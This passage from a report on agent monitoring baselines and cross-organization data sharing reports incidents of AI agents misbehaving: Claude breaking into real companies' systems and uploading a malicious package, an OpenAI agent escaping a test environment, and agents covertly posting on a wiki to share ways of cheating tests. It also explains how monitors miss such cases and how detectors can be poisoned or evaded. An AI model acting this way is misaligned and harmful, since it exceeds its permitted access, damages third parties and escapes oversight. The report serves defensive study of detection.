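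OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced few alerts. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a model reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over five months. None triggered the most severe alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because of deliberate tests. This monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions instead of comparing them with a baseline, but its misses are also hard to measure. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real use.

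To estimate a detection rate, a deployer can plant harmful sessions and count how many the detector flags. If it catches 45 of 50, the true rate for similar attacks is probably between 78% and 97%. The result applies only to attacks the testers thought of. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions avoids that limit but is a poor way to find rare events. If the shop reads 300 and finds none that are harmful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged sessions are harmful, which could still mean almost 200 harmful sessions a month.

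### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Serious incidents can be rarer than one in 10,000. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Claude had been asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

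In August, while assembling records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

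This was a retrospective search for signs of internet access, not a comparison with a learned baseline, but it gives a rare measurement of how uncommon such events are. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first stage flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, and only about one in 1.3 million of those belonged to an incident. Human analysts could not work from alarms that are so rarely right, but the first stage still removed 98% of the reading. The second stage had to be extremely selective, because if Claude had wrongly flagged even one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 to check.

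The base rate also depends on which runs are searched. In the July review, about one run in 23,500 belonged to an incident, nearly 3,000 times the rate in the wider search. If a detector caught 99% of incident runs and falsely flagged 0.1% of the rest, about 4% of its alarms would be correct on the July runs, but only 0.001% on the wider set. A deployer can therefore get more useful alarms by concentrating on the agents most able to do harm. It shouldn't use either base rate for its own agents, though, because few companies instruct their agents to attack computers.

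The wider search found all seven runs again, but it could still miss other incidents. Anthropic knew about those runs when it designed the search, so they were an easier test than incidents nobody had noticed.

Anthropic was able to contact two of the three affected organizations from its July report, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

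When Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the incidents, the live blocking monitors caught them reliably. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI incident because Claude's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A baseline built only from actions would not have been affected by that reasoning, but it might still have missed the incident, because the tests asked Claude to break into computers and much of the activity would have matched the history. A simple rule forbidding any connection to a public address would probably have been more useful than either the reasoning monitor or the baseline.

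### How well detectors do on anomalies that researchers make

Real incidents are too rare to test a detector on, so researchers usually create artificial ones. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns an agent's normal traces in two steps. It first identifies which tools come before others and which can swap places, and uses this to split each trace into short sequences. A language model then writes the conditions under which each sequence makes sense.

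One of TraceAegis's test agents directs patients to the right hospital department. It normally looks up the symptoms, asks for a recommendation and then fetches the recommended department's checklist. From many such traces, TraceAegis might learn that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. It flags new traces that contain an unfamiliar sequence of steps, or a familiar sequence whose conditions don't fit. Checking the conditions fixes a weakness of the old system-call method, which ignored the details of each call.

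The researchers collected 1,300 normal traces from the hospital agent and made 300 abnormal ones. For half of the abnormal traces, they gave the agent improper tasks or malicious tool results, which led to sequences it had never produced. For the other half, they kept a familiar sequence but changed its meaning, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. They did the same for an agent that submits purchase requests.

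With the best model for each task, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal hospital traces and 93% of the abnormal purchasing traces. In purchasing, every model caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, but the best model caught only 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong meaning, and the weakest caught 64. In a separate exercise at a technology company, a red team altered 140 runs, in some cases by making the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the altered runs.

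The best hospital result also had a precision of 97%, but precision depends on the share of abnormal traces in the test data. The reported accuracy implies that the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, about 300 of each, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about ten of the normal ones, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If the shop had the same rates and two harmful sessions among 20,000 a month, it would get nearly 670 false alarms a month and a precision of about 0.3%.

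*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on both normal and abnormal traces, so the definition of normal is stored in the model's weights instead of in written rules. The normal traces were successful runs from 13 kinds of task, such as programming and using websites. To make an abnormal version, the researchers changed one step and had another model continue from there. Some changes caused the task to fail, some added pointless steps, and some made the agent carry on when it should have stopped.

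TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and caught 82.5% of the anomalies, again on a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. It also identified the exact step where the anomaly began in 53.75% of cases, which could save an analyst a lot of reading. None of the untrained models reached 10%. If the precision and detection figures describe the abnormal traces alone, TrajAD wrongly flagged about 17% of normal ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,400 of the shop's sessions a month.

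A detector like TrajAD would have better precision for ordinary faults because they are much more common than attacks. In the Copilot data, about 9% of turns involved a failing command or build that the agent kept retrying. If TrajAD performed equally well on these faults, about a third of its alarms would be right.

TrajAD might not perform equally well on real anomalies, because they differ from constructed ones. When a model writes the rest of a trace after a deliberate error, it may leave patterns that real faults lack, and a detector can learn to recognize those patterns. Human reviewers checked 500 of the TrajAD traces and agreed with 96.2% of the labels. This confirms that the researchers made the errors they meant to make, but it doesn't show that agents make similar errors in daily work. The researchers also trained a version of TrajAD without any tasks set in simulated physical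 environments. It detected anomalies in those tasks almost as well as the full version did, but the same procedure had produced those anomalies too.

The normal traces are also unusually tidy. The hospital agent follows a fixed workflow, and the TrajAD team discarded runs whose reasoning didn't seem sound. A real agent's harmless sessions include confused customers, broken tools and unusual but sensible steps, so false alarms would probably be more frequent. Axelsson raised a similar concern about a large test of intrusion detectors run for the US military. In that test, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false alarms didn't increase, perhaps because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same.

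Before relying on a detector, a deployer can run it on a few weeks of its own traffic to get a realistic count of alarms, and analysts can check how many are false. To measure the detection rate, the deployer would still need to plant attacks.

### Harm that looks normal

Better detection rates won help with harm that doesn't show up against a baseline. Suppose the shop issues about 300 refunds a day, and five of them, at $34 each, go to fraudsters whose kettles arrived intact. The shop loses about $62,000 a year. If the daily number of refunds varies at random, its standard deviation will be about 17, so five more a day won't stand out. Each fraudulent session also has the usual tool calls, cost and access.

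The shop has to look for evidence outside the baseline. It could ask customers to return a random sample of kettles. If one refund in 60 is fraudulent, a sample of 200 has a 97% chance of including at least one.

Customers' reactions are another way to find faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users respond. A customer who gets the wrong refund may complain, and the complaint could lead the shop to a fault that doesn't show up in any of its counts. This works badly for fraud, because the person who benefits has no reason to complain.

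Harm that is already in the history, like the shop's unapproved refunds, looks normal too. Axelsson warned that an attacker could teach a detector to accept illegitimate activity, but a detector can also learn to accept it by accident. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent attacked the same real company in four runs of the same test. If a deployer had built a baseline from those four runs, a fifth attack on the company would have looked like the agent's usual work. TraceAegis is particularly vulnerable because it never discards a relationship between tools once it has learned one. If a harmful sequence gets into the training traces, later normal traces won't remove it, so the deployer would have to delete the harmful trace and rebuild the rules.

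### Departures that nobody is watching for

Some enormous departures from normal go unnoticed because nobody is measuring the right quantity. In May 2026, OpenAI agents doing timed web searches began posting on DSEWiki, a German-language programming site. Their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the agents used the site as a message board for roughly two months, partly to share ways of cheating on OpenAI's tests.

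ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that researchers identified nearly 17,000 edits by agents on a site that had received only about 20 in the previous decade. That is about 50,000 times the earlier monthly rate. Reuters counted more than 15,000, but even that many would have set off any alarm based on the number of edits.

There seems to have been no such alarm. Business Today (2026) reports that a human moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and spent six weeks deleting pages by hand. In late August, two outside researchers found the activity while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. OpenAI later confirmed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such cases. Fortune (2026) then reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

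TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* may go too far in arguing that automated monitoring failed completely, because OpenAI hasn't said how or when it learned of the activity. Nolan reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, so its staff may have noticed before the outside researchers did. Even so, the agents kept editing for about two months despite whatever monitoring OpenAI had.

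OpenAI wouldn't have needed a long history to notice the edits. Read-only agents should make no edits, so counting successful edits to each website would have been enough. Counting them by session might have worked less well. If thousands of sessions had each made a few edits, no single session would have looked extreme, but the total for the wiki would have.

The shop could have the same problem. Its baseline covers refunds, tokens and customer records, so it would miss an agent that started posting messages on a supplier's public forum. The shop can't list every strange thing an agent might do, but it can count any tool, website or type of action that doesn't fit an existing category. A sudden rise in that count would at least give someone a reason to look.

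### Baselines as one safeguard among several

Defenders can fairly reply that baselines work alongside permissions and human review, so nobody should expect them to catch everything. OpenAI similarly tells customers that a flag from its own monitoring means only that someone should review the agent's actions. It also says that monitoring can miss problems and that customers should keep other safeguards, including human approval for actions with serious consequences.

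Weak safeguards can provide strong protection together. If permissions block 90% of harmful attempts, a baseline catches half of the remainder and reviewers catch a fifth of the rest, only 4% get through. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and Anthropic's incidents suggest that it is risky to rely on that assumption. The misconfiguration removed the limit on internet access in tests that deliberately ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges that it and the company that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

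The safeguards also draw on the same people's time. The shop's analyst could spend those 17 hours a month on the detector's 202 alarms or on reading about 200 randomly chosen sessions. The alarms will almost always include at least one of the two takeovers, while the random sample has only a 2% chance of including either. The random sample is much better for finding a common problem that looks normal. If an agent misreads the refund rules in one session out of 60, the sample has a 97% chance of including a case. The shop would therefore do well to reserve some of the analyst's time for sessions that set off no alarm, even in months with many alarms.

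## What data sharing would speed the learning?

Even a deployer with good records sees only how its own agents behave. If the shop's agent starts looking up every delivery twice, the courier could say whether other shops' agents are doing the same, and the model provider could say whether the model behaves differently.

### Who holds which data

| Party | What it sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
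| Model provider | Requests, tokens and tool calls from thousands of customers | Which requests form a session, whether an action took place, whether a person reviewed it later |
| Agent platform, such as Salesforce's Agentforce | Whole sessions from many customers | Agents built elsewhere, events in a customer's other systems |
| Deployer | Whole sessions, the agent's purpose, complaints and other results | Other organizations' agents |
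| Outside service, such as the courier | What many organizations' agents do on its own systems | Who asked for an action and why, the rest of the session |

One company can be in several of these positions, as Anthropic is with Claude Code. In its February study, Anthropic called for industry-wide research on how to link API requests into sessions while protecting customers' privacy.

An outside service may be the first to notice trouble, as with the German wiki and PyPI. But neither had a trace that could explain the activity.

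### How much pooling helps

If an agent completes *n* sessions without a takeover, the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because at that rate the agent would have a 5% chance of seeing none. After 1,000 sessions without a takeover, the rate could be as high as three in 1,000. After the shop's usual month of 20,000, it could be as high as one in 6,700. If 50 similar shops pooled a month without takeovers, they would have a million sessions and could put the upper limit for the group at about one in 330,000.

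Thresholds for extreme values have the same problem. A history of 1,000 sessions contains one beyond the 99.9th percentile on average, and it has a 37% chance of containing none. A million pooled sessions would contain about 1,000 such sessions.

Sharing helps less with averages, because a deployer soon has enough data of its own. Suppose organizations' average running times for one kind of task have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and individual sessions within an organization have a standard deviation of 20. If many organizations have contributed to the shared average, the best estimate gives an organization's own average a weight of

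*n* / (*n* + (20/5)²) = *n* / (*n* + 16)

and gives the rest of the weight to the shared average. Say the shared average is 12 minutes and a new agent's first 10 sessions average 20. The agent's own average gets a weight of 0.38, so the estimate is about 15 minutes. If the agent still averages 20 minutes after 160 sessions, the weight is 0.91 and the estimate is about 19.

| Own sessions | Weight on own average | Typical error, own data only | Typical error, own and shared data |
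|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No estimate | 5.0 minutes |
| 10 | 0.38 | 6.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 160 | 0.91 | 1.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

The shop's customer service agent completes 160 sessions in about six hours, so the shop has little need for other organizations' averages. Those averages would be more useful for an agent that writes a weekly report, which would take about three years to complete as many sessions.

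Differences between organizations limit how much sharing helps. The shared average alone will typically be wrong by 5 minutes for any one organization, however many sessions the others contribute. If the organizations differed by only 1 minute, a deployer's own average would get a weight of 0.29 after 160 sessions, and sharing would stay useful for much longer. If they differed by 20 minutes, the weight would be 0.91 after 10 sessions.

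Sharing therefore helps most with new deployments and rare events. The shop would need about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in a million sessions. That would take over 12 years alone, but three months if it pooled data with 49 similar shops. However, a shop whose payment system never checks for a manager's approval may be at much greater risk than the pooled rate suggests.

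### Five things to share

The ranking below is an argument rather than a finding. It favours data that many organizations could share soon. If sensitivity and effort didn't matter, labelled incidents would probably come first.

| Rank | What to share | Value | Sensitivity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common definitions | High, because the other four depend on them | Almost none | Moderate |
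| 2 | Notices of behaviour change with new model versions | High for a few weeks after each release | Low | Moderate for providers, low for deployers |
| 3 | Distributions by task and agent type | High for new agents, low for established ones | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| 4 | Labelled incidents and near misses | Very high for rare events | High | High |
| 5 | Full traces | High for research, lower for daily monitoring | Very high | Very high |

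**Shared numbers can mislead without common definitions.** *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 public sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, which averaged 45.6 tool calls. That looks almost identical to the average of 44 in Liu and colleagues' Copilot sessions. But *AgentLogs* counts each run of the agent as a session, while most other researchers would call it a turn. Its tasks, which group related runs, are closer to other researchers' sessions and average about 78 tool calls.

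People who use shared data also need to know when recording practices changed. In Richards and colleagues' data, requests for code reviews make up nearly two thirds of the sessions from 24 November to 8 December 2025 and are rare at other times. The researchers suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. A company that took its baseline from that period would overestimate how often cloud agents are asked to review code.

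"Incident" needs a definition too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, while Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four. The two counts are very unlikely to be based on the same definition.

A shared format such as OpenTelemetry's solves only part of this problem. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) had to convert the logs of Claude Code and Codex before comparing them, because the products count input tokens differently and only Codex's logs include how long each tool took.

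A provider could publish a notice of behaviour change with each new model. It would run a few hundred standard tasks on the old and new models and report the differences in tokens, tool calls, running time and choice of tools. All its customers could use the results. A customer's own tasks might change by a different amount, but the customer would know which measurements to recheck and could expect alarms about them.

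Detectors can also perform worse when a different model runs the agents. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested detectors for unsafe behaviour in teams of agents, scoring each by how often it ranked a random unsafe run above a random safe one. When they repeated the tests with a different model, the scores of the detectors trained on labelled examples fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. The new model wrote shorter and noisier messages, which were harder to classify.

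These notices are useful only to deployers that know which model their agents use. In AgentLogs, a quarter of sessions don't record the model.

Sharing distributions by task and agent type would teach organizations more than sharing averages, because agent behaviour is so heavy-tailed. Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions cost $9.70 on average, but the median was 61 cents and the 99th percentile was $178. Percentiles describe a single organization better than averages do, but they are hard to combine. If the 99th percentile for session length is 10 minutes at one company and 60 at another, nobody can calculate the combined 99th percentile from those two numbers. Companies could instead share how many sessions lasted under a minute, from one to two minutes and so on, because anyone can add these counts together.

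The categories must be narrow enough to be useful. A single distribution for "coding agents" would poorly describe both those that work alongside developers and those that work alone. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who mostly work alongside their agents, which made about nine tool calls per prompt. Zhu and colleagues' agents made about 11. GitHub's cloud agents, which work alone until they have something to submit, made more than 45 per run.

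Counts are less sensitive than traces, but they can reveal how much business a company does. A trade association could publish only combined figures and leave out any category with fewer than, say, five contributors. It should also publish how much contributors' figures differ, so that deployers can decide how much weight to give the shared data.

Organizations could share **labelled incidents and near misses**. With the 50 planted attacks in the earlier example, the shop could say only that its detection rate was probably between 78% and 97%. With 1,000 shared examples of similar attacks, it could measure a rate of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. It could also learn about attacks that its own testers hadn't imagined.

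In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 members, proposed a confidential way to share such cases, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites comments on the plan. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members would report cases in which an AI system enters another organization's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects this isn't allowed. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, traces, tool calls and permissions involved, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

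Near misses may be easier to share than incidents, and there are probably more of them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, says voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal incident reporting does.

A collection of incident reports can show what attacks look like, but not how common they are. If 100 companies report 40 takeovers, calculating a base rate also requires knowing how many sessions they ran. The companies would need to report that number too, including in months with no incidents. Even then, the rate would leave out every takeover that nobody detected.

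**Full traces** contain everything needed to calculate the other measurements, but they also contain customers' messages and companies' working methods. Zhu and colleagues compromised by releasing sizes, times and token counts without the text. Their data are good for studying cost but less useful for security. Three general-purpose tools account for over 80% of the calls in each product, so the record often shows only that the agent ran a command or edited a file, not which command it ran or what it changed.

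### A proposed format for exchanging baselines

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for recording agents' actions and exchanging baselines. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the first version in April 2026 and a second in August. Both are individual submissions, which the task force has not endorsed. A search for adoption or criticism found only copies of the draft.

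Under this proposal, the shop would record its $34 refund as an event with ten required fields: the format version, identifiers for the event, the agent and its host system, the time, a sequence number, a code calculated from the previous event, the event's type and category, and the details. The agent or its host system signs the event cryptographically. If someone later deletes the refund, the sequence will have a gap and the next event's code won't match the event now before it. This makes tampering easier to detect, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the signing system from recording false events.

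The draft requires two baselines for each agent, with recommended lengths of 24 hours and 90 days. A large gap between them counts as a warning sign. Ninety days is about 13 weeks, which was long enough in the earlier example to detect a slow rise in complaints passed to people. The draft also requires a signed event for each deployment change, so a detector can tell an approved new model from an unexplained shift.

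Each baseline includes at least the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost per task, how concentrated payments are among recipients, and the agent's usual hours. The list leaves out the number of customer records an agent reads, which is one of the best signs of data theft. It also leaves out the number of sessions behind the baseline, so a deployer that received one wouldn't know whether it came from 10 sessions or 10,000, and couldn't decide how much weight to give it. Implementers may add fields for both.

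A recognized authority would sign a list of the agents in each peer group used for comparison, with a description of the group's purpose. This would prevent an attacker's agent from joining a group with looser limits. But the draft doesn't specify who the authorities would be, and a list of members could reveal what companies use their agents for.

Sharif's draft covers the exchange of baselines in only a few lines. The sender must sign each baseline, state how long it is valid and identify the agent or group it describes. The stated purpose is to let an agent carry its history from one environment to another. This would help the shop if it moved its refund agent to a new platform, but the draft has no method for merging baselines, so 50 shops couldn't use it to combine their data. The appendix that should define a standard form for baselines was missing in April and still missing in August,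 so two companies could follow the draft and be unable to read each other's baselines.

A signature also shows only who sent a baseline, not whether the agent behaved well while the sender was building it. Sharif accepts that the system can't detect harmful behaviour that stays within the baseline. He also advises companies to treat baselines as confidential, because baselines may reveal users' habits. The draft contains a worked example but no test results. In the example, an agent that usually pays around $40 starts repeatedly sending $5,000 to a stranger, which an ordinary spending limit would also stop.

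### Traces that anyone can study

Researchers have already published several collections of traces. Some come from real work and others from tests, including those described in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) and *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025).

| Collection | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | 635,886 runs | Public software projects on GitHub |
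| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers who chose to publish their logs |
| TraceLab | 4,265 sessions | 43 developers' daily work, without the text |
| Nemotron-AIQ | 10,796 runs | Safety and security tests of one report-writing agent |
| WebArena | 8,337 traces | Test tasks on websites |
| Airline, retail and telecom service | 4,448 traces | Tests with four models |
| TRAIL | 148 traces | Test tasks, with errors labelled by experts |

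All the collections of real work in this table cover coding, partly because developers often work in public, where researchers can find the logs. Even for coding, the choice of agents is narrow. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 sets of proposed code changes, all from Copilot's agent, because the researchers needed publicly available traces. Copilot's agent also accounts for nearly all of AgentLogs. The shop could study the 1,824 retail traces to see which steps a customer service agent might take, but those traces come from test tasks and won't show what happens during a Christmas rush.

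Companies with traces from other kinds of work seldom release them. *TraceDance* (2026) describes how to build tests from agents' production sessions, but the researchers did not publish the sessions, so nobody else can rebuild the tests. Salesforce researchers released the synthetic traces from *Parsing the Stream* (2026) but withheld 12 real ones because those were personal working sessions.

Voluntary sharing can also make agents look more successful than they are. SWE-chat includes only sessions that developers saved alongside their code, and developers may not bother to save failed ones. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73 out of 100 to 59 if the data also included abandoned sessions that scored zero and made up a fifth of the total. Richards and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting every run visible on the public projects they studied,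 including failures.

Outsiders can use public traces to check companies' figures. In SWE-chat, the longest turn in a thousand lasts almost an hour, which is between Anthropic's figure and Jellyfish's. Researchers can also combine collections of traces. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and another tool's logs, after checking that no project appeared in both.

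### Training a shared detector without sharing traces

Organizations can also learn from each other's data without exchanging it, through federated learning. A central server sends every organization the same detector. Each organization trains its copy on its own traces and returns only the changes to the detector's internal numbers. The server averages these changes, sends out the improved detector and repeats the process. *FedAT* (2024) used federated learning to detect malicious employees, and *FedLAD* (2025) provides software for testing it on computer logs.

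Yu and colleagues' study is the most relevant to agents. They divided test runs among four simulated operators and compared three ways of training a detector. The scores use the same measure as before, so 50% is no better than guessing:

| Set of test runs | Each operator alone | All data pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| R-Judge | 76% | 81% | 90% |
| AgentDojo | 58% | 68% | 68% |

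Federated training did better than each operator training on its own on all three sets. It also did better than pooling, but it shouldn't have more information than pooling, so that lead probably comes from other differences in how the researchers designed and trained the detectors. In a live test on AgentDojo, the federated detector cut the share of successful attacks from 40% to 23%, while detectors trained by single operators cut it to 32% on average.

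To benefit fully, an operator had to contribute training on its own traces. Borrowing another operator's finished detector did not give the same benefit. Detectors trained on another operator's type of work scored only 54% to 57%, which fits the earlier calculation about averages.

Results from ordinary network security are more mixed. *Entente* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided real network logs among simulated organizations and measured average precision, which summarizes precision across different alarm thresholds. With three to five organizations, federated training scored 0.81 to 0.83 on one set of logs, and pooling scored 0.70. On another set, where the task was to distinguish real connections from invented ones, federated training scored 0.81 to 0.87 and pooling scored 0.96. When the task on that second set was to find actual attacks, both methods scored below 0.01. The logs contained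 only 749 attack events among more than a billion, and sharing didn't overcome such a low base rate.

A dishonest participant could also train the shared detector to ignore its attacks. Xu and colleagues simulated this and found that up to 41% of malicious connections escaped detection on one of two sets of logs. When they limited how much any participant could change the detector, the share fell to about 9% on that set, but 13% to 18% still escaped on the other.

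Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy either. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) warns that the changes each participant sends aren't inherently private, so it adds differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide the influence of individual records. Yu and colleagues also warn against sharing embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, because other researchers have turned them back into nearly the original words.

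Organizations don't need federated learning for most baselines. Fifty shops that want to know how many records a refund agent usually reads can add up their counts in a spreadsheet. The extra work of federated learning makes more sense for detectors that must learn from the text of conversations.

### How to test the ranking

Researchers could test much of this ranking now by treating each of the 40,565 projects in AgentLogs as a separate organization. The average project has about 16 runs, so many have as little history as a new deployment. To test the value of shared distributions, a team could take a project with several hundred runs and hide all but ten. It would set one alarm threshold from those ten runs and another from the ten combined with other projects' distributions, then compare how many false alarms each threshold raises on the hidden runs and how many planted faults it catches.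 If the shared data make little difference, distributions should rank lower.

The same data could show whether a provider's notice of behaviour change would be useful. Many projects have probably switched models, and the data records the model for three quarters of runs. A notice would be useful if the change in tool calls after a switch at some projects predicts the change at others. If the change is different at every project, each deployer would have to run its own tests anyway.

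Researchers could test whether sharing full traces is worth the risk by training one detector on full traces and another on the same traces with the text removed, as in TraceLab. If both detectors catch the same planted faults, companies have little reason to share the text.

Labelled incidents need a different test, because AgentLogs isn't a collection of known attacks. If SAFE goes ahead, it could give half of its reports to some members' security teams and check whether those teams detect the incidents in the other half more often than teams that received no reports.

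## What prevents this sharing, and how have other industries managed it?

Companies hold back from sharing data on their agents mainly because they worry about what it might reveal and who might use it against them. Technology is a lesser obstacle, since fifty shops could pool counts of their agents' behaviour in a spreadsheet. Airlines had similar worries about sharing, yet they now pool records of tens of millions of ordinary flights, which makes aviation the closest precedent for agents.

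### Customers' data and trade secrets

The trace of the cracked kettle session includes the customer's address and complaint. Under European law, such a record isn't anonymous, even without the name, if someone could still work out who the customer is. But most baselines don't need the record. No one can learn anything about a customer from the number of sessions with exactly five tool calls, unless the group is tiny. Incident reports are harder to share, because other shops may need the exact words of a malicious message to recognize the attack. A shop can usually remove the customer's details and keep the attacker's wording.

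Contracts can be stricter than privacy law. A company that runs agents for clients may have promised not to share anything it learns from the work, even counts. It would then need the clients' permission to share them. New contracts could allow the company to share counts while still forbidding it to share text.

Counts can also reveal trade secrets, such as the shop's sales. The shop could share rates instead, such as refunds per 100 sessions, but whoever combines the data needs each shop's session count to weight its rate correctly. So the shops must either trust somebody with their totals or use a method that hides them.

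### Lawsuits and competition law

Suppose the shop shares a baseline that includes its twenty unapproved refunds a week. If it later loses money to fraud, an investor could use that baseline to argue that the shop should have known. The shop's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody calculate the baseline.

Regulators can reduce this fear but not remove it. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's position also wouldn't necessarily stop a customer from using the report in a private lawsuit. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, developing legal protections in aviation took about ten years of discussion and rulemaking with airlines and pilots' unions. Those protections have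 limits. For example, the US rule on recorded flight data makes exceptions for criminal and deliberate acts.

Competition law can limit this sharing because some of the organizations with the most useful data are rivals. Sharing the number of tool calls per refund is unlikely to affect prices, but sharing refund limits could be a problem. If shops learn that their rivals refund only up to $60 without approval, they might all become less generous, even without an agreement to do so.

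US regulators' guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, used to describe a fairly safe way to exchange such information. It covered surveys run by a third party with data more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The regulators withdrew the guidance in 2023, so these conditions are now sensible precautions rather than a guarantee. Agent use can also change a lot in three months. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use quadrupled between mid-August and October. Shops could wait three months to share costs and refund limits, and share less commercially sensitive measurements sooner.

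### Attackers and free riders

An attacker who knows that shops flag any agent above 40 refunds an hour can stop at 39. At $34 each, that is about $1,300 an hour, compared with $10,200 for 300 refunds. The threshold still limits the damage, but the theft could continue for much longer before anyone notices. Shops should therefore keep their thresholds private and give detailed distributions only to members with verified identities. Common definitions and notices about new models contain no thresholds, so anyone can publish them.

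A shop also does best if everyone else shares and it doesn't. Large organizations may be the most tempted to stay out because they gain less from sharing. NBAA, the US business aviation association, says sharing is particularly valuable to operators that generate too little data to understand their own risks, whereas a large retailer generates plenty.

The usual answer is to give results only to contributors. A strict version of this rule would exclude a shop that has just launched its first agent, just when pooled data would help it most. A trade association could admit new members if they agree to start contributing within, say, three months.

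### How airlines pool ordinary flights

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started the US programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), with the industry in 2007. It began with only a few airlines and fewer than a million flight records, according to a report to Congress (FAA, 2020). By 2020, it had 45 airlines and access to more than 31 million records, along with 500,000 safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

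Most of those records come from flights where nothing went wrong. An airline contributes data from its aircraft's recorders, and the software removes details such as the tail number as the data arrive. Analysts can then combine the flight data with radar tracks and written reports. A board of government and industry representatives decides which studies to authorize. Each airline can compare its own operations with a combined norm that doesn't identify the other airlines. A shop might compare its refund agent with a pooled baseline in a similar way.

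MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data. ASIAS says that contributors still own what they submit, that no other contributor can open it directly, and that MITRE has no commercial interest in it. The programme's rules forbid using the data to punish anyone. According to the FAA's report, airlines wouldn't share sensitive data until such protections existed.

The evidence that the programme helps is encouraging but indirect. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits the data with 19 safety enhancements, but that figure counts actions taken, not accidents prevented. A United Airlines executive quoted in the FAA's report says some of the resulting measures were the first that the industry's safety team had approved without a previous fatal accident. But airline safety was already improving before 2007, and nobody can observe how many crashes would have happened without the programme.

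### What pooling missed over Washington

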